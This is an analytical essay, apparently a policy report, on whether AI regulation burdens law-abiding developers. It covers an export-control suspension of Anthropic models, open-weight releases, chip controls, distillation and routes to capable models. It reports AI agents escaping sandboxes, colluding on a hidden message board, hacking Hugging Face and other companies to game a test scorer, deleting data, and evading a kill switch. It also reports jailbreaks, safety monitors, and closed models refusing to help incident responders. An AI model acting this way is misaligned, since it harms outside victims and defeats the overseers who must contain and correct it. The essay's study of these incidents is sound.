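The same wording can thus burden an open developer more than a closed one. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, Harris (2023), who used to work at Meta, set out to design rules for open models and found that nearly all of them also made sense for closed models, but that closed developers could comply much more easily. Unlike SB 1047's critics, Harris concludes that compliance is harder for open developers because their models are more dangerous. The essay calls for a pause on new open releases until developers can show that removing the safeguards costs about as much as training a similar model from scratch.

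In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) also rejects special treatment for open models, arguing that openness doesn't excuse negligence or copyright infringement. Atkinson is a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models. Atkinson would protect only non-profit scientific research, and only if the researchers restrict access to verified colleagues. A model released on those terms would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so the proposal wouldn't help a company like Moonshot AI or a small firm that wants its own copy of a model.

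Whether the extra burden is fair depends on how much harm published models add. The US government examined that question after an executive order by President Biden asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, but didn't rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence about risks and to be ready to act if they grew.

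Since then, California has replaced the approach of SB 1047 with disclosure, a change that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* links to an expert report that strongly emphasized transparency. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish weights. Models have also become far more capable, so the NTIA's judgement of mid-2024 models isn't enough to decide what to do about those of late 2026, and its advice to watch the evidence is now more useful than that judgement.

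### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of people losing access to a model because of a government order involved a closed model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both.

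| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai gives paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 |
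| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general sale |

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

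Anthropic stood to gain from that result, and the government hasn't published an evaluation that would confirm or contradict it. If the result is right, the order kept almost no attackers from getting the specific help described in Amazon's report, since they could get it elsewhere. Even a small harm to defenders would then have outweighed the benefit.

The government had a broader reason to worry, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and someone had got past part of them within days of release. Anthropic also expected that people would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official who read Amazon's report on 12 June could reasonably have wondered whether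 the same method could get past more of the safeguards. Anthropic's tests indicated that it couldn't, but the company needed time to investigate, and the order kept both models off in the meantime.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal authorities for the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered every foreign person in the world, not just those countries.

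The Commerce Department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the new theory is a considerable stretch, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. According to the essay, the department could have pointed to the risk of distillation, but this argument would probably fail because export rules don't treat theoretical access to a technology as a release of it.

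According to the same essay, American export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. That exemption would apply more clearly to published weights than it did to Fable 5. The Commerce Department was already stretching its powers to cover a closed model, and would have had to stretch them further to cover an open one.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked what evidence the Commerce Department had in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability, and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). By then Legion LegalTech,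 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

#### Who lost what

Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so both lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The order stood for 18 days, and the model was unavailable for 19. Open Source Defense gives a figure of 20 days, which fits a count that includes both the first day and the last.

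Different groups lost different things:

- General users lost Fable 5 but kept Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. On a test of long knowledge-work tasks cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Fable 5 scored 1,587 and Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, scored 1,356. These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and on the usual scale a gap of that size means that the stronger side wins about four comparisons in five. Users lost a real advantage, but they were far from having no AI.
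- Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software faced interruptions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to look for tools that adopted the newest model automatically, and to check whether foreign employees could reach it indirectly.
- Anthropic's own foreign employees could not use the models until 26 June, when a second letter exempted them for Mythos 5.
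- The trusted partners lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic got permission on 26 June to restore it for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Others had to wait longer.

The partners' loss of Mythos 5 supports the slogan best. The model had the dangerous abilities and the fewest safeguards, but Anthropic had given it only to organisations it trusted. Suspending it therefore took a defensive tool from vetted defenders for at least two weeks. The suspension would have kept the model from an attacker only if a partner had leaked access or let someone in by mistake.

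After the order ended, programmers with no interest in hacking still had a slightly worse product in July than on 11 June. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also more often diverts harmless coding and debugging requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that users also complained of refusals to basic biology questions.

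OpenAI's customers had a milder experience in the same weeks. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company first limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. It released them more widely in July. Customers had to wait for a new model, which is easier than losing one their work already depends on. This suggests that governments can make a restriction less disruptive by acting before release, when nobody has yet built anything on the model.

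Despite the episode, Anthropic repeated in its statement of 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The suspension came from a confidential letter with no published standard behind it. It is good evidence of the harm a sudden limit on access can do, but we can learn little from it about a law like SB 53, which gives nobody the power to switch off a model.

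### The release of GLM-5.2

While Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong model, GLM-5.2, for anyone to download. Supporters of open weights were eager to cite the contrast, and some accounts sharpened it by shortening the time between the order and the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download on 13 June, the day after the order, but only subscribers to Z.ai's paid coding plan got the model that day. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, dates the release of the weights to 16 June, as does NVIDIA's catalogue entry *GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the open release four days after the order.

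Even with the corrected date, the two events don't show that restricting American models causes Chinese companies to publish theirs. Z.ai had already published the weights of earlier models in the series, so there is no good reason to think it would have kept GLM-5.2 private if Commerce had never written its letter.

They do show that an order to one American company doesn't control what everyone else can get. From 16 June, anyone in the world, including a criminal, could download GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions, while a law-abiding American who had paid for Fable 5 could not use it. This is close to the situation the slogan describes, but it differs greatly in that the law-abiding American could also download GLM-5.2 or keep using Opus 4.8.

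Tom's Hardware overstates the contrast when it calls GLM-5.2 the most capable model that many people outside the United States could legally use. The order cut foreign users off from the best American model, but it didn't cover the next best, Opus 4.8, which beat GLM-5.2 on the long-task test in the same article.

The episode also does not show whether attackers gained anything. Finding out would require knowing how many attackers had been using Fable 5 before 12 June, what they switched to, and whether defenders fixed fewer flaws while the models were off. No published account measures these things, and a 19-day outage may be too short for any effect to appear in cybercrime figures.

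A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines has a model that no official can switch off remotely. But the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes and need expensive hardware, so most people will depend on a hosting company that rents them the model. Willison counted nine of these companies on a single marketplace within a day of the release. Any of them might have to obey an order like the one Anthropic received, and its customers would then have to move to another.

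## Are developers who follow rules safe without them?

If AI is dangerous only when people have bad intentions, as the fifth premise claims, there is little reason to regulate a developer that means well. But if well-meaning developers can do serious harm by accident, a rule that makes them more careful is useful even when every criminal ignores it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

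### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning each copy used software tools to take many actions in a row without a person approving each one. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

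Agents reached the internet on 8 July, found Hugging Face login details left exposed online, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

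The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the models and datasets the company hosts for the public. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI had not named. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

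*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents did it. It found that about 1,200 agents had set up an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking in Hugging Face's systems for information on how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined anyway.

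OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. The company had sometimes unintentionally rewarded its very persistent agents for getting around restrictions, which made them more likely to do so again. The test then gave them problems with no legitimate solution. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

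### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report describes several points at which its staff could have intervened earlier.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
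| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | New alerts led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

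The agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed. OpenAI didn't connect them to the intrusion until 20 July, twelve days later. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently and analysed it with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, after closed models refused to help. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the refusals.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood what the communication between agents meant. Yet responders knew by 27 June that agents were using the message board to move around the network, and nothing required them to stop the test. A clear rule for when to stop, whether the company's own or a government's, might have prevented the intrusion two weeks later.

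### What OpenAI changed, and what happened in September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) remained on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes stronger isolation and a new monitoring system. Automated monitors now examine the actions and available reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

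The technical report estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored, so a developer that adopts it voluntarily is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

On 20 September another research model got past the restrictions on its training environment and contacted a public chatbot service. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was a great improvement on July, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, its second pause in three months,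 and resumed on 1 October. The public could use ChatGPT throughout.

In October OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding such gaps itself is much better for a company than learning of them from a victim, but the results suggest that containing these models will take continual work.

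OpenAI had other accidents too. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later.

### Anthropic's incidents

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

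All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the site from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
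- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated companies' accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the July cases as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

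Newer models did better but still weren't safe. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems.

Both companies employ many safety researchers and disclosed these accidents themselves. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The fifth premise is therefore false as a general claim about AI, although it may describe most crimes that people commit with a chatbot. None of the published accounts describes a death or widespread damage, so the incidents don't show how large an accident at a frontier developer could be. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls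 the intrusion a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### Would a rule have prevented this?

California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when the agents reached Hugging Face, so having a law was not enough. A duty to test models before release wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. The accidents also happened during the kind of testing that such a duty encourages. A government that requires dangerous tests therefore needs to ask how developers will contain those tests.

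Opponents of new rules can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security without being ordered to. Existing law also gives officials some power, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion. But the security improvements came after other companies had been broken into, and each developer still decides how much to spend on preventing more break-ins.

Rules could also make investigations more independent. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, agreed a list of seven questions with them and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on its premises and couldn't run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. However, they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and report no important redactions beyond those they noted.

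METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three investigators work, wants future investigations to have more access. Its requests, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, proposes legally requiring companies to accept such investigations after sufficiently severe incidents. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR wide access to its own four cases for an initial eight weeks.

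### Is the greater danger inside the closed laboratories?

Some of the people most afraid of AI think the dispute over open weights is a distraction. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and the developers can no longer stop it. In their view, the most urgent danger comes from the strongest models, which the leading closed developers build and use internally before anyone else sees them.

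danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, puts the case in terms of recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The essay argues that current open-weight models can't begin this process because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work alone for long enough. Smaller developers couldn't use them for it either, since the research needs enormous amounts of compute. A ban on publishing weights would leave the leading laboratories free to continue, so danielms wants governments to stop frontier development instead. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, which would lose business under a ban.

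This is an objection to the slogan as well as to a ban on open weights. If the main danger is an accident at OpenAI or Anthropic, law-abiding developers need rules most, and it matters very little that criminals would ignore those rules. The July intrusion supports part of this view, because the agents escaped from a closed developer and outsiders could not download their main model. But it doesn't demonstrate a full loss of control, because the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI could still shut them down.

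Astral Codex Ten also doubts that the big companies have their models under control, since nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. The post adds that if the companies solved this problem, a lead of about six months over open-weight models would give their systems time to warn people and prepare defences. But this would help only if the closed models were trustworthy, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are reasons to doubt that.

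### Who can correct a model that misbehaves?

*AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate* argues that controlling the leading laboratories would not be enough. Even if Anthropic and its competitors learned to control their own models, their precautions wouldn't protect anyone from a capable open-weight model running elsewhere. The essay predicts that open models will stay 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model would reach open models fairly soon.

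OpenAI's response in July shows that a single owner can shut down a model when it controls every copy, though finding them all took the company more than a week. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that developers have no shared standards for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Someone running an open-weight model can still switch off their own copy, and may be legally responsible for what it does. In July, though, Hugging Face could deal with one company that had the logs, the weights and the power to stop the tests. If agents running on a downloaded model broke in, Hugging Face might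 first have to find out who was running them.

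## How can a malicious actor get and run a capable model?

The second premise of the argument is that malicious actors can get capable models anyway. They have five ways to try: training a model from scratch, stealing the weights of a closed model, distilling a closed model, misusing one through its interface, or downloading an open-weight model. These routes vary widely in cost and difficulty, so whether the premise is true depends on who is trying and what developers have published.

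### Training a model from scratch

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Buying the chips costs much more than using them for one run. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

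The final training run also accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 12 per cent of the $216 million Z.ai spent over a year, and 23 per cent of the $141 million spent by the Chinese company MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Spending at the frontier has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

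The final training run costs much less for a model some months behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Z.ai trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, this training would cost between $8 million and $38 million, and 10,000 Nvidia H800 chips would finish it in three to eight weeks. This rough estimate leaves out the later stages of training and all the experiments.

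A very successful gang could find that much money. The US Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But Z.ai spent about twice that on research computing in a year. It also employs people who know how to train large models, while Scattered Spider's main skill was persuading IT support staff to reset or bypass login checks.

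The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability also falls over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made training two to six times more efficient each year. If that continued, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost between about $6 million and $50 million in two years. Experts disagree about whether it will continue, and the leading models will be more capable by then. But a restriction that relies on training being expensive gets weaker every year for the abilities that models already have.

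### What chip export controls do

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The ban targets the few states and companies that could train a frontier model if they had the hardware. It makes no difference to a gang, which couldn't afford 100,000 chips anyway.

Z.ai is a good test of the ban because the US government put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which cut it off from Nvidia's best chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, and cites the company as saying it used about 100,000 Ascend 910B processors for the whole GLM-5 family. The article presents this as evidence that the controls have failed.

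The evidence for the Huawei report is mixed. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an article about the February model, traces the claim to Reuters and says Z.ai hadn't confirmed it. The introduction to Z.ai's technical report describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. Z.ai would have needed much of that work even to run the finished model on those chips, so the adaptation doesn't show which chips it used for training.

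Either way, the ban didn't stop Z.ai. If the company used Huawei chips, China can already train a strong model without American hardware. If it used Nvidia chips, it found a way around the blacklist, perhaps by renting them. Denain and Wu note that it seems to rely mainly on outside computing services. The ban may still have slowed Z.ai down, though nobody can observe how good GLM-5.2 would have been if the company could have bought any chips it wanted. Tom's Hardware cites a Council on Foreign Relations report that puts Huawei's newer Ascend 910C at about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running models. The same report projects that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027.

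Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran now have to identify who is using their chips. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing requirements. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

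Scarcity also encourages Chinese companies to find substitutes. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production and more efficient models, though it describes the link with chip production as a correlation. GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek technique that reduces one of the main computations needed to process long texts by a third to a half. DeepSeek and GLM-5's developer both publish their models' weights, so people everywhere benefit from such savings, including people the export controls were never aimed at.

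### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights avoids the developer's monitoring and account bans. The research organisation RAND, as summarised by Zhang, sorts potential thieves into five tiers. They run from amateurs to lone professionals, then crime syndicates and insiders, then the routine operations of the world's leading hacking institutions, and finally those institutions' top-priority operations. RAND's lone professional has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The tiers describe thieves' resources, not how often they succeed.

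Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, that the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to steal the model. This is plausible because someone who lacks expertise and money in one field often lacks them in another. But Google DeepMind is judging its own security. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's internal services, which suggests that developers can overestimate how well they protect their systems.

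Insiders need less hacking skill because they already have access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can help a company that trains its own models, but they would be of little use to a gang, which would need the model's weights and enough hardware to run them.

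### Distilling a closed model

Distillation requires skilled staff and a second model to train, but the closed model's answers are cheap. Tom's Hardware gives list prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5, so a billion tokens would cost $25,000 and $50,000 respectively.

A small distillation project needs far fewer examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that was already capable. Ten thousand examples can refine such a model but can't create one, so an individual or gang that wants to distill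 has to start with weights that somebody else has published.

Large companies can do much more. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege in their joint advisory on distillation (2026) that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, often through resellers that hid who the customers were. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, and they call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

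People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't think distillation can explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the researcher Nathan Lambert considers its impact overstated, as Uren reports. Ball's opinion deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies with a grievance about distillation. Moonshot rejects the allegations, and China accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism", according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*.

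The advisory makes a strong case that distillation happened, but a weaker one about how much it mattered. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale until later in 2025. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total by then. Moonshot could have collected data for the last stages of training in that time, but this data can hardly account for the whole model.

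Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in companies' financial accounts. A company that learns from its rivals should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of its research computing should go on final training runs. MiniMax fits, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded, although that calculation understates the share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

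The dispute also matters for criminals' access to AI, because Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights, and any ability they extract from a closed model can become free to download. If distillation is the core of their work, American companies could delay those downloads by blocking it more effectively. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that better detection would make abilities built on distillation less durable. If Ball and Lambert are right, blocking distillation would gain much less time.

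Rival armies can use the technique too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, even though the models' weights were private.

### Misusing a closed model through its interface

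Using a closed model takes no hardware and very little money. Anyone can open an account in minutes, and the user gets a stronger model than any available for download. The hard part is getting the model to give harmful help despite the developer's safeguards.

These safeguards are imperfect. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's within days of its release. But a closed developer can respond, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, so a method that works one week may fail the next. The resellers in the September advisory show that account bans and regional blocks can't reliably keep out a well-organised customer. The bans and blocks do make access more expensive and less dependable, which probably matters more to a lone amateur than to a well-staffed organisation.

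A government has a different reason to hesitate, because a foreign company could keep records of the questions government researchers send it, share them with its own government or cut off access without warning.

### Downloading and running an open-weight model

Downloading a model takes hardly any skill. GLM-5.2 is about 1.5 terabytes, so it would take a little over three hours to download on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second.

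Running it is harder. Each of the 744 billion parameters takes up at least one byte in the compressed version that most operators would use, so the hardware needs more than 744 gigabytes of very fast memory. Hugging Face recommends at least eight Nvidia H200 chips for GLM-5, which is the same size. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a suitable machine could easily cost a few hundred thousand. According to the article, two top-end Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each could also run it, but very slowly.

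Few people need to buy the machine, because they can rent one. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for a slightly older Nvidia chip, so eight chips would cost about $290 to $580 a day. A criminal could pay for a week's use with the proceeds of a modest fraud. A user can also pay a hosting company for each request, as Tom's Hardware recommends. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million tokens of output. The hosting company can monitor requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can, but a customer who loses one account can use the same model through another host.

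In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured what attacks might cost. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. It also compared costs on short hacking tasks, pairing each open-weight model with a closed one of roughly similar ability and counting only tasks that both models always solved.

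| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its own costs may have differed. V4-Pro's very low price isn't directly comparable with the others because it got less far into the network than the other three models. Even so, the most expensive run in the table costs so little that the price would stop almost nobody who had access to one of these models.

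*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion, and the prices above are evidence against it for anyone who only wants to run a model. The argument is more convincing for fine-tuning, which takes more hardware and skill. But the framework also points out that a single modified copy can spread to many users, so only one person has to do the fine-tuning.

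### Which routes are open to whom?

The table gives a judgement about each route for three kinds of actor, assuming that developers go on publishing models.

| Route | Lone individual | Criminal group | Well-funded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Unrealistic | Unrealistic at the frontier; very difficult below it | Realistic, given chips and experts |
| Steal weights | Unrealistic, except for an insider | Possible, most likely with an insider's help | Realistic |
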